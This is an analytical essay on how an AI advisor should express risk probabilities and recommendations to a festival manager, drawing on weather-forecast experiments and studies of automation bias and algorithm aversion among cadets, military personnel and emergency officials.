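People who write assessments prefer words because words come naturally and don't imply a calculation that nobody made. A study that Mandel and Irwin cite found that 99.9% of probabilistic forecasts in US National Weather Service tweets used words. But several studies have found that readers would rather receive numbers.

A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that the official scale's seven steps should be reduced to four. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the scale. The analyst adds that colleagues wasted time debating whether an event was "likely" or "very likely", and that no person or LLM can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

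That is wrong about the bottom of the scale, though it may be right about the middle, where merging two steps seldom changes a decision. The expected loss from a given disaster is five times as large at 1% as at 0.2%, even though the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. The article uses "quite unlikely" for anything under 30%. If that is the lowest of the four steps, it would cover the crush, the flood and the attack, as well as risks on both sides of the 0.5% threshold for moving the campsite.

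False precision is a more serious worry for an AI advisor, which can produce "1.37%" as easily as "1%". The remedy is to round the figure and state the analytic confidence separately. Replacing "1%" with "remote" hides the size of the estimate without making it better founded. The strongest practical reason Mandel and Irwin accept for using words is convenience for the writer, which hardly matters when the writer is a computer program.

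Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its verbal judgements between 2004 and 2011. Staff objected at first that the scores looked like scientific measurements, but they got used to the scores and paid closer attention to the judgements. A score out of ten would still be too coarse for the festival, where the flood's probability would round to zero.

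Words can also slant a message. "There is some chance of flooding" and "flooding is unlikely" both fairly describe a 1% risk, but the first draws attention to the flood and the second to its absence. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same probabilities.

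### The flood and the attack in words and in numbers

The official terms for the flood can make the risk seem too low or too high. A manager who takes "almost no chance" literally will leave the tents on the low ground, even though the risk is twice the level that justifies moving them. If she reads "remote" as Dhami and colleagues' participants read "remote chance", she will think the expected loss is $21m rather than $0.7m.

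Adding the official range in brackets was the format that did best in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may take the range as the analyst's own interval for the event, when it only defines the word. "Almost no chance (1–5%)" would suggest to the manager that the flood risk is around 3%, three times the advisor's estimate. The advisor's actual range is wider, from 0.2% to 5% depending on the gauge.

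An advisor that followed Directive 203 would have to misuse the lowest term to describe the attack's probability, or say nothing. If it wrote "almost no chance (1–5%)", the expected loss would appear to be $1m to $5m instead of $0.2m. That would move the attack from last place to first on the festival's list and could draw money away from the crush and the flood.

"About 1%" and "about 0.2%" avoid all of these errors. "About" helps because a bare figure can mean exactly, at least or at most that amount. Small percentages can still be misread. A hurried reader might mistake 0.2% for 2%, or for a probability of 0.2, which is 20%. Mandel and Irwin found that people with weaker number skills agreed less with NATO's scale, as Wintle and colleagues had found with the American one, so using defined words instead would not clearly help those readers.

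### Frequencies, time periods and reference classes

Writing "1 in 500" removes the decimal point and gives the manager something to picture. But it makes threats harder to compare, because 1 in 500 is a smaller risk than 1 in 100 despite containing a larger number. Using the same base for every threat solves this, as in "10 in 1,000" for the flood and "2 in 1,000" for the attack.

Evidence on frequencies such as "1 in 10" is thin, since the experiments on intelligence scales used percentages. Mandel and Irwin report a 2016 study in which people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw "common" alongside "up to 1 in 10" did so by far more than those who saw only the number. An advisor could therefore give the percentage and the frequency together, but should be wary of adding a word like "common" to explain them.

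A frequency also needs a unit. "A 1 in 500 chance of an attack" means an attack at one festival in 500, but a reader might take it to mean one visitor in 500, which would mean 40 victims at an event with 20,000 visitors.

The time period matters just as much. Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance in any given year a "100-year flood". If that risk were spread evenly over the year, the chance in a three-day weekend would be about 1 in 12,000, and the expected loss at the campsite would be under $6,000. Moving the tents for $0.35m would then be a waste. The advisor's 1% refers to the festival weekend alone, so a manager who mistakes it for a yearly figure will make the wrong decision. ODNI requires analysts to state an event's timing and nature clearly along with its likelihood, partly so that others can later check the judgement's accuracy.

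A comparison such as "flooding is now more likely" needs both the old and the new probability, since the phrase could describe a rise from 1% to 1.2% or from 1% to 5%.

The reference class is the set of past cases from which an estimate comes, and changing it can change the answer. Suppose there were two vehicle attacks at 1,000 outdoor festivals, which gives a rate of 0.2%. Of those festivals, 100 had a public road beside the crowd, as this one does, and one of the attacks happened there. The narrower class gives 1% and raises the expected loss from $0.2m to $1m. It resembles the county's festival more closely, but it rests on a single attack. Even if the road made no difference, a group of 100 festivals would have an 18% chance of including at least one attack. The manager can't weigh that choice unless the advisor reports it:

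> The chance of a vehicle attack during the three-day festival is about 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000 festivals. This is the rate at outdoor festivals in general. At festivals with a public road beside the crowd, like this one, the rate was 1%, but that figure comes from one attack at 100 events.

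## Giving a probability, a recommendation or both

A manager who reads that the campsite has a 1% chance of flooding still has to decide what to do. The advisor could recommend moving the tents, with or without giving the probability. Psychologists at the University of Washington compared these options in experiments on winter weather. Their participants were students playing for small sums, but like the manager, they had to choose between paying for protection now and risking a larger loss.

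### The road-salting experiments

LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments with a task adapted from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006). On each of 120 simulated nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads to prevent ice. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing and $6,000 if it did not, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. After each decision, participants saw the actual temperature. At the end, they received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000.

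In the first experiment, one group saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. The other groups also saw either the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a computer aid's recommendation to salt or not. The aid applied the 17% rule every night, so anyone who always followed its recommendation would have made the best possible decisions.

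LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so luck didn't affect the scores. The table covers the 150 students who received the more accurate forecasts first. Its last two columns show errors on nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 23%, close to the threshold.

| Shown with the temperature | Nightly cost above the best possible | Trust (out of 5) | Salted when not worthwhile | Failed to salt when worthwhile |
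|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Both groups that were given a probability made significantly better decisions than the group given only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The recommendation made no significant difference to decisions or trust, because participants stopped following it after an average of three nights.

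Explaining the recommendation did little to change this. In a follow-up with 164 students, LeClerc told some how the 17% rule followed from the costs, and others that the advice would be worth following in the long run even if it often looked wrong. Neither explanation significantly reduced the average cost of their decisions or increased their trust. The unexplained advice did reduce errors near the threshold, from 41% with the temperature alone to 35%.

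When the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify salting, people who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted more often than people who saw only the temperature. Those who reported using a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 participants who saw a probability, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. A manager who sees a 1% chance of a flood could easily make the same mistake, since the threshold for moving the campsite is 0.5%.

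LeClerc also tested less accurate forecasts by raising the average temperature error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F for half of the nights. Everyone's decisions got worse, but those of participants given a probability worsened less. Their nightly cost above the best possible rose from $91 to $355, compared with a rise from $140 to $521 for those given only the temperature. On nights when salting was right under both sets of forecasts, participants given a probability salted more often when the forecasts were less accurate (72%, up from 64%), while those given only the temperature salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The forecast temperatures were the same in both sets, so only the probabilities showed that a freeze had become more likely.

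Among students who received the poor forecasts first, however, those given a probability did no better than the others. They also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than people who had received accurate forecasts from the beginning (2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9).

### Whether a recommendation adds anything to a probability

Accounts of these experiments disagree about whether adding a recommendation to a probability improves decisions. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract by LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), reported that people given both did no better than people given only a probability. LeClerc's dissertation and Joslyn and LeClerc's 2012 journal article report that people given both made the best decisions.

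Both claims appear to concern the last of the three experiments, the only one in which anyone saw both a probability and a recommendation. Its 170 students saw a temperature forecast either alone or with a recommendation and a probability, given as a percentage or a frequency. The average expected cost per night was $1,121 with the forecast alone, $1,034 with the percentage and $1,054 with the frequency, so the combination beat the forecast alone. But no group saw a probability without a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether the recommendation contributed anything.

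The only way to find out from these data is to compare separate experiments. In the first experiment, a probability alone saved $49 or $50 a night relative to the temperature alone. In the last, with similarly accurate forecasts, the combination saved $87 or $67. The difference of $17 to $38 may be a gain from the recommendation, but it is weak evidence for either account, because the temperature-only groups in the second and last experiments differed by $27 a night despite doing the same task with the same forecasts.

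The combination also did not eliminate participants' reluctance to act at low probabilities. Near the threshold, when they should have salted, participants failed to do so 60% of the time with the percentage and 51% with the frequency, compared with 55% for those given only the temperature.

### False alarms

The evidence for the opposite step, adding a probability to a recommendation, is much better. It comes from an experiment on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. The effect may explain why LeClerc's participants gave up on the computer aid. On the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting on 42, and 25 of those 42 stayed above freezing.

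*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) varied the chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salting. LeClerc's dissertation gives the full results for 354 students, who each made decisions for 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers set the aid's threshold at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more missed freezes. Some participants saw only the temperature and the recommendation, and others also saw the chance of freezing.

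| Aid recommends salting from | False alarms | Nightly cost of always obeying | Actual cost, recommendation alone | Actual cost, recommendation and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

People with only the temperature averaged $1,084. Across all four settings, adding a probability to the recommendation saved about $50 a night. It also made people more willing to follow good advice. At the correct 20% setting, participants with the recommendation alone made the recommended choice 11% more often than people who had not seen it, and participants with both the recommendation and the probability made that choice 20% more often than the same group.

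Reducing false alarms had less effect. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. At the 10% setting, which gave the most false alarms, participants did $37 a night worse than at 20% and followed the advice less. Some of that loss may have come from worse advice rather than from participants ignoring it after false alarms, since always following the advice to salt at 10% costs $43 a night more.

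The false alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, whereas the county would face a rate of 99% if it moved the campsite at every 1% flood risk. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated for nothing said they would do so again, but that research concerned hurricanes, which residents can see on the news. If the advisor says only "move the tents" and the weekend is dry, the manager may reasonably conclude that the advice was wrong. Had it told her that the chance of a flood was 1%, she would have expected a dry weekend. Joslyn made the same argument to the US television station WSOC-TV, saying that a number helps to explain why a forecast event didn't happen.

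### Forecasts that change from day to day

Developers might also worry that users will stop trusting an advisor that keeps revising its estimates. Weather forecasters have the same fear. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, describes how forecasters in western Washington kept a public warning of extraordinary winds in place in October 2016 after their model began to show a much lower risk. The winds never came, and the forecasters were widely criticised.

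In Burgeno's three tightly controlled experiments, 683 participants, also students, decided whether to close schools because of snow. They lost 2 points for closing, or 6 points for staying open if at least six inches fell. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday. Trust fell when the forecast changed between the two days, and fell further when Tuesday's forecast proved wrong. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.24 and 0.61 for changes and between 0.69 and 0.79 for errors.

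A fourth experiment gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on a real snowstorm. Errors again reduced trust, but changes between the paired forecasts slightly increased it. Most of these changes were upwards and the snowfall usually confirmed the trend, so this result may not hold for other storms. When making their own estimates, the students gave Tuesday's forecast about ten times as much weight as Monday's, which suggests they understood that it replaced the earlier one.

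Half of these students also saw the chance of six inches or more. They trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions, though the gain was only 0.06 points per decision. In Burgeno's first experiment, showing a probability had not helped. The stated chances ran from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time, whatever the stated chance. Burgeno thinks this mismatch may be why. If so, a probability has to be calibrated to help.

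These results are evidence against smoothing an advisor's estimates to make it look steady. If a river reading raises the estimated flood risk from 1% to 5%, the advisor should report the new figure at once and explain the change. The results don't undermine the National Hurricane Center's preference for steady forecasts, because Burgeno's students made one decision after seeing both forecasts and never had to reverse an evacuation.

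### What professionals want to know

Students who make dozens of decisions with instant feedback soon learn how good a forecast is, but emergency managers get far less practice. In *When Uncertainty is Certain*, Cross and LaDue (2021) interviewed 35 emergency management staff in 14 counties in the southeastern United States, where storms form quickly and varied terrain makes them hard to predict. The interviewees had dealt with storms that arrived with little or no notice, storms that were forecast but never came, and gaps in the information they received. They had changed their procedures so that they could adapt quickly when a forecast changed unexpectedly, and they kept working with the forecasters. Cross, LaDue and colleagues (2019) had called this "amiable distrust" in an earlier conference talk. Amiable distrust seems a healthy attitude to an AI advisor too, although interviews can't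 show whether it led to better decisions.

Weather forecasters also use AI advice. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about two experimental models, one for severe hail and one for the type of storm. The forecasters reviewed how each model worked, what data its developers had trained it on, how accurate it had been and how its output compared with that of the tools they already used. They decided gradually whether to trust a model.

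*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog forecasts. Some forecasters were excited by AI. Others cared little about how developers had built a product. They cared more about how often its predictions came true and whether it helped them do their job. Labelling a product as AI did not put them off.

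Vehicle attacks are too rare for an AI advising a festival to have a track record of predicting them. It could show the manager how its forecasts of storms and heat at earlier events compared with what happened, and say plainly that it has no such record for attacks.

### The demand for a yes or no

Busy officials may have no patience for probabilities. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that having 61 models of a storm's track was no help: "We need less data and more decision-level information." Early findings in *An Examination of Decision-Making by Emergency Managers During Severe Weather Events* suggest that managers have to reduce a lot of information to a choice between two options. The US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) reports that members of the public want someone to explain the uncertainty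 in a forecast but don't want to interpret it themselves.

Doubt can also delay decisions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which students imagined deciding whether to book a holiday. Those who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew the result, and were willing to pay to put off the decision.

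Walsh was right about the 61 tracks, but a single percentage takes a second to read. The road-salting decision was also a yes or no, and people made it better with a probability than without one. Some professionals are also comfortable with uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* reports a small survey in which people interested in using such forecasts said their organisations had a fairly high tolerance for uncertainty and false alarms. The advisor can limit delay by setting a deadline for the decision.

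A worse problem with a bare yes or no is that it depends on costs the advisor may not know. Moving the tents for $0.35m is worthwhile because the expected flood loss is $0.7m. If the only higher ground belonged to a farmer who wanted $0.65m for the weekend, the move would cost $1m and the tents should stay where they are, even though the flood would be just as likely.

The manager probably knows what the farmer is asking, but the advisor probably doesn't. The $70m also includes a judgement about how much the county should spend to prevent a death, and that judgement is for her and the elected officials she answers to. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that weather forecasts serve many decisions and decision-makers, so no single assumption about costs will suit them all.

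LeClerc's false-alarm experiment shows how advice based on the wrong penalty can raise costs. Participants were advised to salt only when the chance of freezing was at least 40%. That threshold would suit a company facing a $2,500 penalty, but the participants faced a $5,000 one. Always following the advice would have cost them $1,138 a night, more than salting every night. People who saw the chance of freezing along with the advice had average costs of $997, compared with $1,042 for those who saw only the advice, presumably because knowing the chance helped them judge when to overrule it.

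An advisor can give Walsh his decision-level information without hiding the costs. If no river reading is available, it might write:

> I recommend moving the tents to higher ground before Friday. The chance of flooding at the campsite between Friday and Sunday is about 1%. I have assumed that the move would cost $0.35m and that a flood would cause $70m in losses. If the move would cost more than $0.7m, I recommend leaving the tents where they are.

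A manager in a hurry can stop after the first sentence. If she has just heard the farmer's price, she can see from the last sentence that the recommendation no longer applies, without doing the arithmetic that almost none of LeClerc's participants did on their own.

Sometimes the manager has no time to read four sentences. She can work out the costs in advance and, for example, tell the advisor in the spring to recommend a move whenever the flood risk is above 0.5%. If the advisor then says only "move the tents now", it is using her threshold rather than one a developer chose. She would have to update the threshold if the costs changed. At the farmer's price, it would rise to about 1.4%.

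## How often security personnel trust AI advice too much or too little

A manager who knows the advisor's threshold knows what its advice assumes, but she still has to decide whether to believe the advice. Researchers have studied this decision in simulated tasks with soldiers, cadets and emergency officials. Some experiments found too much trust in AI and others too little. Several measured something closely related to trust that is easy to mistake for too much or too little of it.

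### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That leaves two ways to fail:

| | Decision-maker follows it | Decision-maker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-trust (algorithm aversion) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-trust (automation bias, causing a commission error) | Appropriate reliance |

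Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

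For a forecast, "right" means right on the evidence available at the time, even if the weekend then turns out dry.

Even a sensible person can't avoid every error in the table. Suppose an advisor is right nine times in ten, the manager can't tell which advice is wrong, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Her best policy is to follow the advice every time, which means acting on wrong advice one time in ten. She can do better only if something, such as a stated reason for doubt, helps her tell bad advice from good.

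The table has no cell for a danger that the advisor never mentions, because the manager then has no advice to follow or reject.

### The effect of knowing a little about AI

The largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

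In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also described its source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity with AI, factual knowledge and practical experience into an index of AI background. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The estimated rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% at the top. They likened this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

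Switching more often doesn't necessarily mean trusting too much, though. The advice was right about half the time, so people in the middle of the index had more chances to correct a mistake as well as to make one. An appendix on people who had done badly during practice gives better evidence that knowledge helps. Among the switches they made between right and wrong answers on the algorithm's advice, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

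The drop at the top of the index is also based on data from few people. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was close to 0.9.

Switching after AI advice also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing can reasonably defer to an extensively tested system, even though its advice will sometimes be wrong.

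How well tested the algorithm was made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, while people with above-average trust switched more often when it was well tested. Showing managers an advisor's track record may therefore have the least effect on those who most distrust it.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken the earlier survey in 2022.

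For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a visual guide:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
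| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best guide to over-trust because it covers only rounds where the advice was wrong. Even that row probably understates the cadets' advantage, because wrong advice can overturn a right answer only if the person had one to begin with, and the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

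The figures for rejected advice are much harder to use. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to match it. They say they analyzed only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant, but the 1,592 rounds in the table don't fit that description. With five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice in each round, 702 people would be expected to receive AI advice in 1,560 rounds, whether or not it contradicted them.

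The count appears to include participants who answered "enemy", received the correct advice "enemy", and kept their answer. If half the advice was correct, the public "rejected" about 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe unless these participants were counted as rejecting it. These counts can't establish the paper's conclusion that under-trust was far more common than over-trust in both groups.

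Cadets switched more often when the source, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested (a rate of 0.085) than when it was described as still in testing (0.046). The matched public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (0.117 and 0.114). These rates are useful only for comparing conditions, because the rates in the paper's summary tables, which cover every round with advice, are about twice as high, at 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public.

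Kahn and colleagues call the two descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but both refer to how much testing the source had undergone. Participants never learned how sure the source was about a particular aircraft, so the result doesn't show whether people respond sensibly to an advisor's analytic confidence.

The cadets' attention to testing also didn't make them more accurate. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" source was no more reliable than the other. The cadets relied on a claim they couldn't check, as a county does when it buys an AI product based only on the vendor's claims.

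It is uncertain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Kahn and colleagues point to the cadets' training in decision-making and AI at West Point, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took the survey after chatbots had become widespread. After the researchers controlled for group, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Among the public, the share who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, but among cadets it was 7 points smaller.

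### Decisions to strike or shoot

For *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of a real AI system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

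*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, although legal scholars often assume that officers will rubber-stamp any target an AI system proposes. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

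A gap in approvals shows that personnel gave the AI less weight than they gave a human officer, but not that they were wrong to, since refusing a bad strike is appropriate reliance. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the extra approvals go to sound targets. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's recommendations, which is more encouraging than a rise in approvals alone.

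In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference in either direction. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian Army Journal, 2026) describes how 81 officer cadets each watched 12 film clips of a stranger near friendly troops. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, the objects on screen had correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI vision system.

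Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly changed how often the cadets chose correctly. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, then in the sharper version of one set of clips, cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the object was a camera, which left many errors that correct labels could have prevented. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it would have detected cadets routinely obeying the labels.

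*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper on these experiments, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people are confident in what they see. Their confidence seems to have been misplaced with the camera.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have trusted their own eyes. They also suggest that some cadets may have ignored the labels entirely because the instructions included a warning that the labels could be wrong. Every cadet received this warning, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

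### Crisis simulations and emergency officials

People also react to how much power an AI system has. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025), Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University put national security professionals through a simulated crisis. They became wary and reluctant to be assertive when they saw AI tools shaping key events, but not when AI was absent or gave human analysts only limited help. How strongly they reacted depended on their training.

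This caution disappeared among a small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession. The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, says that they acted recklessly and accepted risks. The school reports almost 700 American and European participants, whereas the paper's abstract describes decision-makers from across the United States.

The VCU Wilder School also summarises two later simulations that Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI had the authority to make decisions, but behaved much more as people do in a traditional crisis when it served as a tactical aid.

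Hesitation can be justified or mistaken, so these results don't fit in a single cell of the two-by-two table. But they suggest that the festival manager might react differently to a system that sends evacuation orders by itself than to one that recommends moving some tents.

*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports an earlier pair of experiments on cyber conflict, in which technical expertise helped decision-makers judge how useful and credible an input was. When they believed that a human was also involved, this benefit shrank and they were willing to act on less information. Labeling an advisor's report "Reviewed by an analyst" could therefore be risky if the review was very brief.

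In an experiment reported in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu studied 322 Chinese emergency officials, the people most like the festival manager. They varied whether an AI's recommendation matched the officials' own way of reasoning and whether it expressed empathy. Matching reasoning made officials much more willing to adopt the recommendation, while empathy had a weaker effect. Zhong and Xu argue that familiar reasoning gives officials a rationale they can defend if they are blamed later.

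That is a plausible motive for a public servant, but the study measured whether people adopted the advice, not whether they were right to. An advisor that has learned to argue like an emergency manager could also persuade people to accept a bad plan.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The aircraft and film experiments varied whether the AI was right, which makes it possible to tell over-trust from justified trust. The results on strikes and on emergency officials compare how readily people acted on advice from different sources or in different styles.

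The stakes also differed, as did the effect of saying no. An officer who refuses a strike leaves things as they are, whereas neither answer in the aircraft task was the cautious one. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

If the festival manager rejects the advisor's recommendation, the tents stay where they are, so if she is afraid of blame she may find it easier to ignore a flood warning than to act on it. This is an inference from decisions about killing, and it may not apply to moving tents, which protects people. If she expects an inquiry after a flood, fear of blame might make her more likely to act on the warning.

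People's responses to the advice also depended on what they could see for themselves. The Australian cadets were looking at the stranger, while the aircraft participants saw a partly hidden picture for a few seconds. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds combined tighter time limits with more hidden features and always came last, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. A manager who can see that the campsite is dry today may find that more convincing than a percentage chance of a flood next Sunday.

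Training is the hardest factor to judge, because the results are mixed and none of these studies assigned people to training at random. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and Whyte's respondents with technical expertise judged AI inputs better than those without it. But correct labels didn't help the Australian cadets, even though they had practised shooting scenarios and almost half had taken a university course in military ethics.

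The two aircraft experiments couldn't detect omission errors. When no advice arrived, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers couldn't tell whether relying on the AI had made participants less watchful. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the festival's most damaging failure, a flood that the advisor never mentioned.

### Why hedging everything can make matters worse

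If a developer tries to reduce automation bias by attaching the same warning to every recommendation, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check before acting", people may disregard good advice along with bad. The Australian result suggests this danger, and the West Point cadets' behaviour is consistent with it. The cadets switched about half as often when the source was still in testing, although its advice was just as likely to be right.

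Putting a warning on every recommendation can do harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations over a year, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the manager follows 70% of them without being able to tell which are right. Adding the warnings cuts that to 40%.

Alternatively, the advisor could express doubt about only the 30 recommendations with the weakest evidence, of which 15 are wrong. The manager would follow 40% of those 30. She would follow 90% of the other 70 because she has seen that the advisor expresses doubt when the evidence is weak.

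| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Same warning on everything | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Doubt on the 30 weakest only | 10.5 | 15.5 | 26 |

The blanket warning reduces over-trust errors from 14 to 8, as the developer wanted, but it also doubles the number of times the manager rejects good advice. Researchers who measured only over-trust would conclude that the warning was a success.

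Selective doubt does better because the manager more often follows the 70 recommendations that the advisor doesn't hedge. Half of the 30 doubtful ones are wrong, so she makes 15 errors among them whether she follows all, some or none. If the lack of hedging didn't raise her trust in the other 70, and she still followed only 70% of them, she would make 38 errors in total, the same as with no warnings.

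Failing to protect against a flood would harm the county far more than an unnecessary move. This strengthens the case against the blanket warning when it leads her to reject correct advice to protect people. If the gauge is offline but the heat forecast has a good record, the advisor should express doubt about the flood estimate and give the heat forecast without a disclaimer.

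## Wording and procedures that reduce over-trust

An advisor that is unsure of a flood estimate can hedge a sentence, highlight the doubtful words, ask the manager for her own view first, or give her the evidence and let her decide. As with the blanket warning, getting people to follow less advice helps only if most of the advice they stop following is wrong.

### Why the same disclaimer on every answer carries no information

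A warning is informative if it appears more often on wrong advice than on right advice. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the effect:

odds that advice is wrong, given a warning = odds beforehand × (share of wrong advice with a warning / share of right advice with a warning)

The advisor that hedged only its 30 weakest recommendations put warnings on 15 of its 20 wrong ones (75%) and 15 of its 80 right ones (18.75%), so wrong recommendations were four times as likely to carry a warning. When the manager sees a warning, the chance that the advice is wrong rises from 20% to 50%, and when there is no warning, it falls to about 7% (5 in 70).

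A disclaimer on every recommendation doesn't help the reader tell right advice from wrong, because it appears on both. If 20% of the advice is wrong, the chance that any one recommendation is wrong is still 20% after she reads the disclaimer.

A new user can learn from such a disclaimer that the system makes mistakes, but she learns this only once, and it applies to the system in general rather than to today's flood estimate. The disclaimer may also prompt people to think harder. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer with two other methods: highlighting uncertain words and implying the answer without stating it. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance the most and added no significant time. The other two methods only reduced over-reliance, and they slowed people down.

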